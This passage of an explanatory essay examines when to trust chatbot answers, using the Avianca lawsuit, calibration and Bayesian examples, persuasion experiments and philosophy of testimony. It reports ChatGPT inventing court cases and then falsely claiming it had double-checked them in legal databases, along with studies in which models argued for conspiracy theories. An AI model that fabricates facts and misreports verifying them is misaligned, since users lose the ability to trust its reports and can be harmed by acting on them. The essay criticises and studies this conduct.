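# Confident Wrong Answers: When to Trust What a Fluent Machine Says

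## What a confident wrong answer is

Chatbots are programs that converse in ordinary language. The American company OpenAI released the best known, ChatGPT, in November 2022. Chatbots answer questions on almost any subject in clear, confident prose, but some of the answers are false. Researchers usually call these false answers hallucinations. They are hard to spot because they read like the true ones, and a user who asks the chatbot whether it is sure may get another false answer that supports the first.

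### The Avianca case

The best-known example comes from a New York lawsuit. Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca over a knee injury from a metal serving cart on a flight from El Salvador. Avianca asked the federal court to dismiss the claim as too late under the Montreal Convention, a treaty that gives passengers two years to sue. Mata's lawyer, Steven Schwartz, wanted to argue that the airline's bankruptcy had paused this deadline. According to his firm's *Memorandum of Law* (Maulsby, Minkoff and Alger, 2023), a billing error had cut off the firm's access to a database of federal cases, so he tried ChatGPT. He thought it was a kind of search engine, according to a sworn declaration reprinted on a law professors' blog (The Volokh Conspiracy, *Lawyer Explains How He Used ChatGPT to Produce Filing*).

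The judge, P. Kevin Castel, described what happened next in his *Opinion and Order on Sanctions* (2023). Schwartz first told ChatGPT to "argue" that the bankruptcy paused the time limit, and it did so without citing a case. He then typed requests such as "provide case law" and "show me more cases", and "the chatbot complied by making them up". One invented case, *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, came with a volume and page number. The version that later reached the court named three real appeals judges, one of whom sat on a different court. Schwartz put the invented cases into a filing of 1 March 2023, which his colleague Peter LoDuca signed. Two weeks later Avianca's lawyers told the court that they could not find most of the cases. The court could not find them either and ordered copies. Schwartz went back to ChatGPT and obtained what looked like excerpts from six of the opinions,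 which went to the court on 25 April.

At some point Schwartz also asked ChatGPT about the cases directly. The wording appears in *A Lawyer's Filing "Is Replete with Citations to Non-Existent Cases"* (2023), a May blog post kept in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports on AI failures. When he asked whether Varghese was a real case, the reply was yes, with the citation repeated. When he asked for the source, the reply began with an apology for earlier "confusion", although the only earlier answer in the transcript was that yes. It then stated that "upon double-checking" the case "does indeed exist" and was available on Westlaw and LexisNexis, the main commercial databases of American law. When he asked whether the other cases were fake, the reply was that they were real and in the same databases.

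ChatGPT had by then made false statements of two sorts, inventing a case when a lawyer wanted one and vouching for it when he doubted it. Schwartz swore in his *Affidavit* (2023) of May that ChatGPT had "assured the reliability of its content", which suggested that the vouching had fooled him. In his June declaration, however, he said he had asked the question only after the judge's order of 4 May, when the cases were already before the court and he already suspected the answer, and that the reply confirmed his suspicion. Castel found the explanations "shifting and contradictory" and counted them as evidence of bad faith.

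If the June account is right, the reassurance deceived nobody, and the damage came from the original inventions and the excerpts. Schwartz had been explaining away the evidence against the cases before he received any reassurance. When he couldn't find Varghese, he recalled thinking, "Maybe it's unpublished" and "Maybe it was appealed." So the episode clearly shows a machine reaffirming a falsehood, but it is poor evidence of how that affects the reader.

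Castel made a similar distinction when he judged the lawyers. He wrote that the record "would look quite different" if they had come clean soon after the March brief or the April orders. Instead, they "doubled down", and he imposed a $5,000 penalty.

### How a language model produces an answer

A chatbot runs on a language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to produce text. It works in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the conversation so far, the model computes a probability for every token that might come next. The program picks one, usually one of the more likely ones, adds it to the text and repeats the process. *On trusting chatbots*, by the philosopher P.D. Magnus, describes the resulting sentences and longer passages as next-word predictions stitched together.

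The mathematics behind this is short. Adam Kalai and Santosh Vempala give it in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023). If $P$ is the probability that the model assigns and a text consists of the tokens $w_1, w_2, \dots, w_n$, then

$$P(\text{text}) = P(w_1) \times P(w_2 \mid w_1) \times \cdots \times P(w_n \mid w_1, \dots, w_{n-1}).$$

The probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on the tokens before it. Any program that can predict the next token can therefore also write, one token at a time. But predicting and writing have different aims. A good predictor of legal prose assigns a high probability to plausible case names where case names usually go, and when the same program writes, it supplies a plausible case name there. Kalai and Vempala showed that a model that predicts text well can be expected to produce some falsehoods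 even under ideal conditions.

After the name of an American appeals case, legal writing nearly always gives a volume number, an abbreviation for the series of law reports, a page number, and the court and year in parentheses. A language model learns this pattern well because countless documents follow it. Only a handful of documents may contain the numbers for a particular case, and none do if the case doesn't exist, but the model fills in numbers anyway. Unless its makers have connected it to a database, it never looks up the case and stops on finding nothing. Each token takes about the same amount of computing whether the sentence turns out true or false. Readers are used to taking an appeals judge's style as a sign of knowledge, because a person who can write that way has usually spent years with the law. A language model picks up the style much more easily than the facts, and even its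 imitation can be shallow. Castel called the legal analysis in Varghese "gibberish", and noted that the opinion confused its own plaintiffs and broke off without a conclusion.

ChatGPT produced the reassurance by the same process. It had not consulted the legal databases and had no way to do so, as Magnus points out. The programmer Simon Willison (2023), in *Lawyer cites fake cases invented by ChatGPT, judge is not amused*, offers a likely explanation of the wording. People who are asked "are you sure?" often answer that they have double-checked, and the training text probably contains many such exchanges. ChatGPT's answer to Schwartz's question therefore drew on no new information and did not independently confirm the first answer.

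ChatGPT's defence of the fake case, Varghese, was not inevitable. When Willison asked ChatGPT to summarise it that May, the same prompt sometimes produced a realistic fake and sometimes an apology that no information was available. In February 2025 Craig Ball, a lawyer who specialises in electronic evidence, could still get a later version to defend eight more non-existent cases, as eDiscovery Today reported in *Craig Ball Got ChatGPT* (2025).

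Prediction is only the first stage of making a chatbot. Developers then adjust the model to produce the kind of answers human raters prefer. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that the usual tests also favour assured answers, because they give a lucky guess more credit than an "I don't know". Many chatbots can also search now. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Nadia Hicks, 2026), for instance, describes a connector from the non-profit Free Law Project that lets an AI assistant look up real court decisions. When a chatbot with such a connection says it has checked, that may be true, whereas the same statement from the ChatGPT that Schwartz used could not have been.

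### Errors, confidence and calibration

A *plain error* is a false answer that the chatbot gives without signs of certainty or argument and drops when questioned. A *defended error* is a false answer that the chatbot gives with assurance or reasons, or argues for when questioned. Varghese was a defended error on both counts. According to Maulsby and colleagues, ChatGPT answered requests for case support with "Certainly!" and what it presented as a brief excerpt. It also vouched for the case afterwards. Either count is enough, so a false answer is also a defended error if the chatbot asserts it flatly but withdraws it at the first sign of doubt, or mentions it casually and then argues for it at length.

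*Expressed confidence* is how sure the words sound, or the percentage the speaker states. The High Court of England and Wales warned in *Ayinde v London Borough of Haringey* (2025) that chatbots' answers may contain "confident assertions that are simply untrue". A *hedge* is a phrase that marks doubt, such as "I think" or "I'm not sure, but". Hedges help only if they apply to the doubtful part. One of the replies that Ball obtained used "it appears" for the court's denial of part of a challenge and "may have" for its dismissal of other claims. These hedges cast doubt on the outcome of the case but not on its existence, although the case had never existed. A standing notice helps even less. ChatGPT's homepage warned in 2023 that it "may occasionally generate incorrect information", which Schwartz's lawyers said could apply to virtually any web search. They had an interest in saying so, but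 such a notice doesn't help users tell one answer from another.

*Internal confidence* is the probability that an answer is right, as estimated from the model's own workings or from repeated sampling. The first method uses the probabilities the model computes while producing an answer. The second involves asking the same question many times and counting how often the answers agree, on the assumption that inventions vary more than facts do. The Avianca papers contain an example of such variation, since Schwartz's lawyers quote a reply that dates Varghese to 2009, while the screenshots show 2019. A real case would have only one date, although two replies prove little.

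How confident a chatbot sounds may differ a good deal from what its internal workings would show. Research reviewed in *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) found that larger models are reasonably well calibrated on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions. Yet *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) describes models as systematically overestimating their chance of being right, and attributes this partly to the later stages of training. Both can be true, because a model may contain a usable signal of its uncertainty that its written answer doesn't reflect.

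*Calibration* is agreement between confidence and accuracy. Of the answers that a well-calibrated speaker gives at 80%, about 80% are right. Suppose a chatbot gives 200 answers, half of them at 90% and half at 60%:

| Stated confidence | Answers | Right | Wrong | Wrong answers a trusting reader expects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 100 | 70 | 30 | 10 |
| 60% | 100 | 60 | 40 | 40 |

The answers in the upper row are more accurate but worse calibrated. Someone who trusts the 90% will find three times as many errors as expected, while the reader of the lower row will find more errors but knows to look for them. Even perfect calibration may not help a reader pick out the wrong answers, since a chatbot could achieve it by attaching "60%" to every answer and being right 60% of the time. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* uses "calibrated" in a related sense, to describe the probabilities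 a model gives to pieces of text, which users never see.

*Overreliance* is accepting a machine's answer when it is wrong. The term describes what the person does, so it applies whether or not the answer sounds confident.

None of these definitions requires a view on what, if anything, a chatbot means by its words. Error, lying and indifference to truth are different things, and the Avianca record has an example of each. The outside lawyers who represented Schwartz made a simple error when they listed three of the fake cases in their own table of authorities, which they noticed and corrected. LoDuca lied when he told the court he was away on vacation, because he knew this was false and wanted the court to believe it so that Schwartz would get more time. A speaker who is indifferent to truth does not care whether a statement is true or false, and Schwartz came to see ChatGPT this way, as responding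 "without regard for the truth". Several philosophers make the same charge and call it "bullshit", a technical term from Harry Frankfurt. A false sentence about Varghese looks the same to its reader whichever description fits the chatbot.

### When to believe it, and what to change

Court filings continued to cite fabricated cases after 2023. Damien Charlotin, a researcher in Paris, has found 2,334 court cases with such material, as Amanda Robert (2026) reports in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*. More than 800 of the decisions in his database involve licensed lawyers, Hicks notes, though most concern people representing themselves. The quarterly count is now falling, from 462 in the first quarter of 2026 to 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 logged in the fourth quarter up to late November. Charlotin attributes the decline mostly to better models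 and tools, and does not think hallucinations are a major problem.

However, his figures cover only what courts noticed, and invented cases are the easiest falsehoods to notice because a search of the records exposes them. Hicks also describes errors that only a careful reader would catch, such as citing a real case that does not support the point or making a concession that subtly hurts the client. As models improve, such errors may make up more of those that remain.

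LoDuca signed the March filing without reading any of the cases in it because he trusted a colleague of more than twenty-five years. Castel held that this was not enough, but it did give LoDuca some reason for his trust. Schwartz had never used ChatGPT professionally before, and had little to go on beyond press reports and how the answers looked. This raises the question of when, and on what grounds, a person may believe a chatbot. There is also a practical question. If people believe chatbots too readily, should developers change how they train them or present their answers, or should people change how they check those answers?

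## Whether a defended error does more harm than a plain one

OpenAI's Model Spec (2025), a public document on how its models should behave, ranks the possible outcomes when a model faces a question it may not be able to answer. A confident right answer is best, followed by a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and, last, a confident wrong answer. Few people would dispute that last place, but confidence also makes right answers more useful, and a model that always knew whether its answer was right would have little reason to give a wrong one. So it takes further argument to show that developers should want less persuasive chatbots, or that an error does more harm because the chatbot defends it.

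### The argument in four steps

The argument that a defended error does more harm runs as follows:

1. People accept a defended error more often than a plain one, because assurance and reasons are what they expect from someone who knows.
2. They check it less often. An answer that sounds doubtful prompts a search, and one that sounds certain does not.
3. When they check by asking the same chatbot, the error survives more often, because the chatbot argues for it instead of dropping it.
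4. The reply then becomes a further reason to believe the error. The person had a doubt, raised it and got an answer, and now has less cause to look elsewhere.

All four are empirical claims about what people do, and any of them could be false. The second has some support from experiments in which people checked confident advisers less. Something like the third happened when a group of management consultants questioned a chatbot's answers and it responded with more arguments.

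The fourth step depends on what questioning a speaker is for. DeBenedetto and Peruzzi (2026) say that cross-examination in court aims mainly at "higher-order defeat" of a witness's testimony, meaning that the lawyer looks for evidence about how far to trust the witness rather than about the events. This can work even when no other record of the events exists, because someone inventing a story usually finds it harder to supply consistent detail than someone remembering one. Questioning a chatbot achieves much less if it can produce detail as easily for an invented court case as for a real one. Anyone who still treats the exchange as a test will become more confident in the answer while learning almost nothing about whether to trust it.

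### Counting the false beliefs

A simple formula combines the steps. Let $e$ be the error rate, $a$ the share of errors that people accept unquestioned, and $d$ the share of questioned errors that they accept after the chatbot's defence. Then

$$\text{false beliefs per answer} = e \times \bigl(a + (1-a) \times d\bigr).$$

Steps 1 and 2 raise $a$. Step 3 raises $d$, and so does step 4, because people who take the reply as evidence stop looking. The table uses invented numbers to compare two chatbots over 1,000 answers each.

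| | Plain chatbot | Persuasive chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate ($e$) | 0.10 | 0.06 |
| Share of errors accepted unquestioned ($a$) | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Share of questioned errors accepted after the defence ($d$) | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| Errors | 100 | 60 |
| Errors accepted unquestioned | 50 | 42 |
| Errors accepted after the defence | 5 | 11 |
| False beliefs | 55 | 53 |

The persuasive chatbot makes 40% fewer errors than the plain one but leaves almost as many false beliefs. Each of its errors has an 88% chance of leaving a false belief, compared with 55% for the plain chatbot, so by this measure a defended error does 1.6 times the harm of a plain one. If the persuasive chatbot had the plain one's manner, its 60 errors would have left 33 false beliefs. Raising $a$ alone would increase that number to 44, and raising $d$ alone to 48.

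The harm from persuasion is limited, however, because persuasion can at most turn every error into a false belief. The plain chatbot leaves 55 false beliefs per 1,000 answers, so any chatbot with an error rate below 5.5% will leave fewer, however persuasive it is. If models keep getting more accurate, accuracy will eventually matter more than persuasiveness in this kind of comparison. The formula also counts every false belief as equally bad, although a wrong drug dose matters more than a wrong date, and it doesn't account for people who later learn the truth from someone else.

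### When confidence is evidence

Believing a confident speaker is often reasonable. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, shows when:

$$P(\text{right} \mid \text{sure}) = \frac{P(\text{sure} \mid \text{right}) \times P(\text{right})}{P(\text{sure} \mid \text{right}) \times P(\text{right}) + P(\text{sure} \mid \text{wrong}) \times P(\text{wrong})}.$$

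Suppose two speakers, again with invented numbers, are each right 80% of the time. Anna sounds sure in 90% of her right answers and 20% of her wrong ones. When she sounds sure, the probability that she is right rises from 80% to 0.72 / (0.72 + 0.04), or about 95%. When she sounds unsure, it falls to about 33%, so her hesitation is informative too. Ben sounds sure in 95% of his right answers and 90% of his wrong ones. When he sounds sure, the probability that he is right rises only to 0.76 / (0.76 + 0.18), or about 81%. Ben sounds sure more often than Anna, but his confidence is almost uninformative because he sounds sure nearly as often when he is wrong as when he is right.

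A listener who mistakes Ben for someone like Anna will give his answer a 95% chance of being right, when the actual chance is 81%. Suppose the listener then asks Ben whether he is certain, and he says yes. If he were like Anna, and if his second show of confidence were independent of his first, the probability would now be about 99%. At Ben's actual rates it is about 82%. The listener's attempt to test the answer has therefore increased the overestimate from 14 points to 17.

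A defence may also affect how the listener treats evidence they have not yet seen. Endre Begby argues in *Evidential Preemption* (2021) that anyone who is justified in taking a speaker's word is also justified in trusting the speaker's assessment of the evidence. If the speaker warns that others will disagree, the listener can then reasonably discount that disagreement when it comes. A chatbot would be giving such a warning if it said that a court case was genuine but missing from free databases. Schwartz, the lawyer in the Avianca case, thought of a similar excuse himself.

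Butzer (2024), in *Against Evidential Preemption*, replies that such a warning does not by itself justify ignoring people who disagree. Suppose a passer-by says that it is two o'clock, but that other people may say it is four. The sensible response is to trust the passer-by less. If a professor of constitutional law gives a similar warning about a Supreme Court decision, a listener may be justified in ignoring the regulars at the local bar, but the justification comes from the professor's expertise. The warning gives no reason to ignore another scholar of equal standing.

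If Butzer is right, a chatbot's defence of an answer deserves about as much weight as its record on such questions supports. Defended errors would then do little harm to a listener who knew that record and reasoned well. But Butzer accepts that such defences often work as rhetoric. In those cases the harm depends on how much people overrate the chatbot, and measuring that takes experiments rather than philosophy.

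### The case for persuasive chatbots

The formula above leaves out right answers. Most of a good chatbot's answers are right, and whatever leads people to accept its errors will usually lead them to accept its right answers too. Suppose both chatbots are wrong 6% of the time and differ only in manner. People accept 50% of the plain chatbot's answers without question, right or wrong, and 70% of the persuasive one's. When people question a right answer, they end up accepting it 50% of the time with the plain chatbot, which gives way easily, and 90% of the time with the persuasive one. These numbers are also invented. Per 1,000 answers, the persuasive manner adds about 20 false beliefs (53 instead of 33), but people reject only 28 right answers instead of 235.

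On those assumptions, the plain manner is better only if a false belief is more than ten times as bad as a missed truth. In medicine or law it sometimes is, but that is a value judgement that experiments on chatbots can't settle. The trade-off would mostly disappear if a chatbot defended an answer only when it was correct and otherwise backed down.

There is evidence that explicit corrections work better than soft ones for some audiences, though not necessarily for all. In *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026), people rated the accuracy of false statements before and after reading a chatbot's response. For English and German speakers, only an explicit refutation reliably moved beliefs in the right direction. After indirect pushback, fewer than 29% of ratings in either language marked the false statement as inaccurate, compared with 44% for German speakers and 47% for English speakers after an explicit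 refutation. For Chinese speakers, only a mixture of affirmation and indirect pushback changed beliefs significantly.

The psychologist Tom Stafford defends persuasive chatbots on broader grounds. His essay *Language models are persuasive* (2025), subtitled "and that's a good thing", draws on two large studies of political persuasion. One of them, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), reports experiments with nearly 77,000 adults in Britain, in which language models tried to change people's minds on political issues. Models instructed simply to be as persuasive as possible moved opinions by 8.3 percentage points, while those instructed to concentrate on facts and evidence moved them by 10.6. Techniques from psychology, such as recasting an issue in terms of the listener's moral values, did worse than the simple instruction.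 The amount of checkable information in the conversations explained 44% of the variation in persuasive effect between conditions.

Stafford takes this as good news for human rationality, because the models persuaded as people do, by citing evidence and making arguments, and not through some special trick of wording. He also expects the effect to correct itself, because people who find that models spread lies will stop trusting them, and the models will then become less persuasive. He compares models with books, which people have been able to fill with lies for thousands of years, and says societies have developed ways of coping, including conversation, the press and fact-checkers. He argues that persuasion against the facts may work for a time, but that whoever's case best fits the truth has the advantage in the long run.

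His first point needs a qualification, because persuasive information need not be accurate. Hackenburg and colleagues found that the settings that made models more persuasive tended to make them less truthful. For one version of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, 62% of claims were accurate under the instruction to use facts and evidence, compared with 78% under other instructions. Stafford responds that when the researchers told a model to make things up, its false claims increased but its persuasiveness did not, which suggests that falsehood is a by-product of the effort to persuade and not the cause of its success. That seems right, and it is a good reason to think that honest persuasion can work just as well, but it does not help people who already believe the false claims.

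People also seem not to notice false claims. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) found almost no correlation (0.05) between the share of false claims in a conversation and people's sense that the other party had "lied or made things up". False claims were as strongly associated as true ones with people feeling they had learned a lot. The harm may fade, since the models' effect on political attitudes in the same experiments shrank from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months. But a belief about a drug dose may fade differently from an attitude to policy, and people often act on an answer the same day.

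*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) tested more directly whether truth has an advantage. Almost 4,000 Americans each discussed a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a model that argued either for it or against it. In the first experiment, the model raised belief by 13.6 points on a 100-point scale when it argued for the theory and lowered it by 12.1 when it argued against, a difference that could be due to chance. The case against the theory did better in some respects. It moved about 16% of people by 40 points or more, while the case for the theory moved 7% that far. In a later experiment, the model was told to use only accurate claims, which cut the rise in belief to 4.6 points without weakening the case against. Even then, the model could mislead by selecting and arranging true statements to suggest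 a false conclusion, so a defended error can be wrong even when every reason given for it is correct.

Stafford's prediction about trust is harder to test, because it concerns years of use and these conversations lasted minutes. In the first conspiracy experiment, trust in AI rose after both kinds of conversation, and slightly more after the misleading kind. When Costello and colleagues pooled all four experiments and kept only the conversations in which the model had followed its instructions, the other kind had the small advantage. Neither result shows people withdrawing trust from a source because it lied, but they did not yet know that it had. Once the researchers admitted the deception and had the model correct its false claims, belief in the conspiracy theory dropped below its starting level.

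Outside an experiment, nobody arranges that second conversation. People have to discover an error before they can distrust the chatbot for it, and if the four-step argument is correct, defended errors are the ones they are least likely to discover. Most errors are harder to expose than an invented court case. Distrust also makes people accept fewer right answers as well as fewer wrong ones, unless they learn which subjects a chatbot gets wrong. Stafford may still be right about the long run, but his mechanism should work best where errors surface quickly and easily, and he gives little reason to expect it to work elsewhere.

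### Compared with what?

Whether a chatbot does harm depends on what people would have believed without it. If it leaves them with 53 false beliefs per 1,000 questions, it does good when a search engine or a confident relative would have left them with 80, but harm when a reference librarian would have left them with 20. Ben Tappin, a co-author of both Hackenburg studies, makes this the main point of his essay *Are AI Chatbots Harmful or Beneficial?* (2026). He compares it to medicine, where a drug can look beneficial against a placebo but useless against the existing treatment. He notes that political advertising is full of spin and selective quotation, so a persuasive chatbot that is sometimes inaccurate could still be better than what voters would otherwise have seen.

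Several experiments have compared chatbots with search engines. Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search*, had 1,147 people in Britain research political topics, such as immigration and climate change, with either a chatbot or a search engine. Both groups came to believe more true statements and fewer false ones, by nearly the same amount. A second trial found no difference when the researchers told the chatbot to be persuasive or to support whatever the user already thought. There was no sign of the damage many people had feared, though the estimates are uncertain. In the first trial, the plausible range for the chatbot's advantage ran from minus a third of the total gain to plus half of it.

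Results from the United States are similar. In *AI chatbots and political learning*, Taylor and Richey found that people who used ChatGPT to read up on crime rates and vaccine safety learned more than people with no help, and about as much as people who used Google. Ash, Galletta and Opocher gave some Californian voters a chatbot that could draw on the official voter guide for the November 2024 referendums, and others a traditional digital guide. Voters with the chatbot did better on in-depth questions and were less overconfident. A fluent machine therefore need not make people overconfident, at least when it has a reliable document to work from. Chatbots do less well against experts. Tappin cites a review of experiments that compared them with scientific information from bodies such as the World Health Organization. In some experiments, people who used the chatbot ended up with beliefs that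 were at least as accurate, and in others their beliefs were less accurate. Most of this research used older models without internet search, so newer ones may do better.

These studies are good evidence that chatbots in general don't make people worse informed, but weaker evidence about defended errors. The researchers compared whole chatbots with whole alternatives, mostly on well-documented topics, and people can gain knowledge on average while still holding a few false beliefs very firmly. The trial with the persuasive instruction comes closest to testing defended errors, but it measured beliefs across a topic, not which individual errors people accepted.

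As Tappin says, the right comparison depends on its purpose. Someone deciding whether to ask a chatbot should compare it with a search engine, a friend or going without an answer. A developer deciding how the chatbot should phrase its answers or respond to doubt should compare it with a plainer-spoken version of the same chatbot. The four-step argument is about the developer's choice. A chatbot can be more useful than a search engine and still do avoidable harm by defending its errors.

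Luettgau and colleagues point out that most search engines now offer AI-written summaries. A person who doubts a chatbot's answer and checks it with a search engine may find the same error there and understandably mistake it for independent confirmation.

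## Believing a chatbot by default, or only on its track record

Nobody can check every answer, so anyone who uses a chatbot regularly takes some of its answers on trust. Philosophers study the same problem between people. They use the word *testimony* for telling someone that something is so, whether in court or in ordinary conversation. Since the eighteenth century they have disagreed about whether a listener needs a reason to trust a speaker, and some now apply their answers to machines.

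### The dispute over human testimony

David Hume held that people are right to believe testimony only because they have seen that reports usually match the facts. Philosophers call this view reductionism, because it reduces trust in other people to perception, memory and inference. In its modern form, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony*, a listener needs positive reasons to think the speaker reliable, and those reasons must not themselves rest on testimony. Some reductionists ask for reasons to trust testimony in general. Others, including Elizabeth Fricker, ask only for reasons to trust this speaker on this occasion. If a friend says he has a new puppy, it is enough that he usually tells the truth about such things.

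Thomas Reid thought that people naturally tend to believe what others tell them, and that they may rely on that tendency. On this view, called non-reductionism, a listener may accept what a speaker says unless there is reason to doubt it. Reid argued that if trust came from experience, it would start weak and grow, but it is strongest in childhood and experience restrains it.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemology of Testimony* surveys the modern arguments, which are partly about whether people can use Hume's method in practice. C.A.J. Coady objected that most of what people count as confirming a report is hearing it from somebody else. James Van Cleve replied that he had personally confirmed thousands of reports, from reports that the Grand Canyon exists to reports that there is beer in the fridge. He thought that how many of his checks came out right mattered, not how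 many reports he had checked.

Critics of non-reductionism say it permits gullibility, because it seems to let readers believe an anonymous blogger if they have no particular reason for doubt. Jennifer Lackey imagines someone finding a diary that an alien has dropped, written in what looks like English. The finder has no evidence against it, but also no idea whether aliens are honest or whether the words have their English meanings. Lackey thinks it would be irrational to believe the diary, though some non-reductionists disagree.

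Reductionism has difficulty explaining how small children learn from what they are told. A three-year-old has not confirmed enough of her parents' reports to have good reasons for trusting them, yet she seems to learn from them all the time. Fricker exempts young children from the requirement to have such reasons. Van Cleve accepts that their beliefs lack proper justification and says they are justified only in a practical sense. Lackey points out that the rival view has a similar problem. Under that view, listeners must stop believing when they have reason for doubt, and a child too young to appreciate reasons can't do that either. Sanford Goldberg answers that parents do it for them by keeping bad information away.

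Lackey's own view is a hybrid. The listener needs enough reason that relying on the speaker isn't irrational, which is less than reductionists demand, and the speaker must be reliable. This fits chatbots fairly well, since most users have some modest reason to trust one, such as months of useful answers, but usually can't tell whether it is reliable on the question at hand. On Lackey's view, the lawyer Steven Schwartz could not have learned anything from ChatGPT's answer about Varghese, however good his reasons for asking, because ChatGPT was not reliable.

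### The case for trusting machines by default

Tyler Burge gave the most ambitious defence of default trust in "Content Preservation" (1993). Graham's "Sincerity and the Reliability of Testimony" (2016) reconstructs the argument in two steps. An intelligible statement is a sign of a rational source, because producing one takes beliefs, intentions and reasoning. A rational source is a sign of truth, because a being that reasons will have mostly true beliefs and will not normally make claims on matters it knows nothing about. So a listener may accept an intelligible statement unless there are stronger reasons not to.

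The obvious difficulty is that lying can be rational. Burge answers that reason has the function of presenting the truth regardless of anyone's interests. A liar goes against that function, and a listener who sees no sign of a special motive may presume that the speaker is not lying.

The argument doesn't mention human beings, and Graham says it would apply equally to "a Martian or an intelligent blob". Burge extended it to computers in a 1998 paper on the four-colour theorem, which holds that four colours are enough for any flat map if no two neighbouring regions may match. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken had proved the theorem in the 1970s by reducing the problem to 1,834 cases that a computer checked, a calculation too long for anyone to check by hand. Some philosophers concluded that the theorem rested on a kind of laboratory experiment, and that somebody had to establish the computer's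 reliability first, as with any instrument. Burge compared the computer to memory instead. A mathematician who remembers proving a lemma last week doesn't test her memory before using the lemma, and people may likewise accept the computer's result unless they have reason to suspect an error.

According to Graham (2018), in *Testimony and the Scope of the Apriori*, Burge had by 2011 given up the claim that testimony can justify a belief independently of sense experience. But he still held that taking people's word is reliable in normal conditions, which is the claim a chatbot user would need.

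The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a simpler case from Christopher Green. A credit card company calls a customer about suspicious activity, and the voice turns out to be computer-generated. The customer learns the same fact as they would from a human clerk, through the same ability to understand speech, and the two calls may feel identical. Green sees no reason to put the belief formed from the computer's call in a different category from the one formed from the clerk's.

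In *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*, Bell (2026) proposes reasoning about machines as if they testified, without claiming that they literally do. This is similar to how scientists use a model to study another system, and it applies unless a known difference between machines and people matters to the question. Bell lists the likenesses and differences. For example, a human expert's competence corresponds to a system's reliability in a subject, but sincerity has no counterpart in a machine. Someone choosing between two AI systems could then consider their track records and any sign of bias, as they would when choosing between two human experts.

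Together, these arguments make a respectable case for default trust. A user who demanded a reliability study before believing a chatbot about the capital of Mongolia would miss many truths, as would a traveller who demanded references from a stranger giving directions. But Bell's method does not by itself favour default trust. A reductionist could adopt it too, and would then require the same grounds for trusting a chatbot as for trusting a person.

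### When fluent prose is no longer a sign of knowledge

Burge's first step now looks doubtful. In 1993, an intelligible page about appeals procedure almost certainly came from someone with beliefs about the subject. A language model can write an intelligible page about a case that never existed, so its fluency is poor evidence that it has the facts.

The computer proof doesn't save the argument. Appel and Haken's program worked through the cases as they would have done themselves, only faster, and at any moment they could in principle have said which case it had reached and what it was doing there. Nobody can explain in that way how a large language model reaches an answer. The exception is when the model writes out a formal proof and a separate, well-understood program checks each step. But then the reader is trusting the checking program, and most questions people ask chatbots have no such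 checker.

Rational people wrote the training text, so a defender could argue that a chatbot's prose is still an indirect sign of reason. Freiman (2023), in *Analysis of Beliefs Acquired from a Conversational AI*, considers treating a chatbot's output as the joint testimony of all those writers but rejects the idea because none of them intended to tell the user anything. A simpler objection is that none of them was writing about Varghese, though thousands of lawyers may have written sentences like the ones ChatGPT produced about it.

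Burge could give a better reply. As Graham explains Burge's account, a way of forming beliefs has to be reliable in *normal conditions*, roughly those in which people acquired it. People learned to understand speech from other people. If they move into abnormal conditions without noticing, they keep their right to believe what they hear until they have a reason to doubt it. So a customer who mistakes a company's chatbot for a human clerk may be fully entitled to believe it, even when it is wrong.

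This protects only people who don't know that a chatbot writes equally well whether or not it has the facts. Anyone who knows this already has a reason for doubt. A non-reductionist might answer that everyone knows people lie and make mistakes too, and that this doesn't stop anyone asking for directions. That is fair, but whether the comparison holds depends on how often chatbots are wrong and on what sort of question. Once non-reductionists have to appeal to error rates to defend default trust, they require much the same evidence from an informed user as reductionists do.

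Training a chatbot to be truthful also doesn't justify believing it by default. Graham's main doubt about Burge is that a thing can have a function without performing it reliably. A rabbit's mechanism for detecting danger may give mostly false alarms, because a false alarm does the rabbit little harm. Likewise, training a chatbot to give true answers shows what its function is, but someone still has to measure how often it succeeds.

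### The chatbot as an instrument

If measurement settles the matter, it seems natural to treat a chatbot as an instrument. Ernest Sosa, whose view Freiman discusses, thinks that people may trust their senses without further grounds but need a rational basis for trusting an instrument, which they build up by using it and finding its output correct. Applying this view to chatbots has the advantage of requiring no assumptions about their beliefs or sincerity. It also helps with errors that a chatbot defends. If a chatbot without access to a database states that it has double-checked a case, the statement is more output from the same instrument. It does not settle whether the first answer was right, just as rereading a thermometer does not settle whether it is accurate.

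Ordinary instruments measure one thing. A fuel gauge responds to the petrol in the tank, so a driver who found it accurate on Monday can use it on Friday. But no single quantity determines a chatbot's answers, so a good record on French verbs is little evidence that it will be right about drug doses.

Freiman objects that theories of instruments focus on the device and how people perceive its signals, and largely neglect statements in natural language. Theories of testimony do cover such statements, but they assume a human speaker who has intentions, can bear responsibility and is someone it makes sense to trust. (Supporters of the assurance view go further and say that listeners are entitled to believe a speaker because the speaker accepts responsibility.) Freiman therefore proposes a third category, *technology-based beliefs*, for beliefs that people get from a non-human source's statements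 in natural language.

The category describes the situation accurately, but it doesn't tell anyone when such a belief is justified. Bell makes this complaint about Freiman's later concept of "AI-testimony", and adds that narrow definitions can exclude the interesting cases. Freiman's definition requires that no human be directly involved in producing the output. If a student asks several chatbots for an essay and hands in the best one, her professor may learn something from it, but her choosing it might mean it doesn't count as AI-testimony. Still, Freiman's stress on content suggests that testers should measure reliability separately for each type of statement, such as case citations or registration deadlines, rather than for the device as a whole.

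### Magnus's five methods

Few users have such measurements. Magnus asks whether they could instead rely on five methods people already use to judge claims online, and finds that all of them fail.

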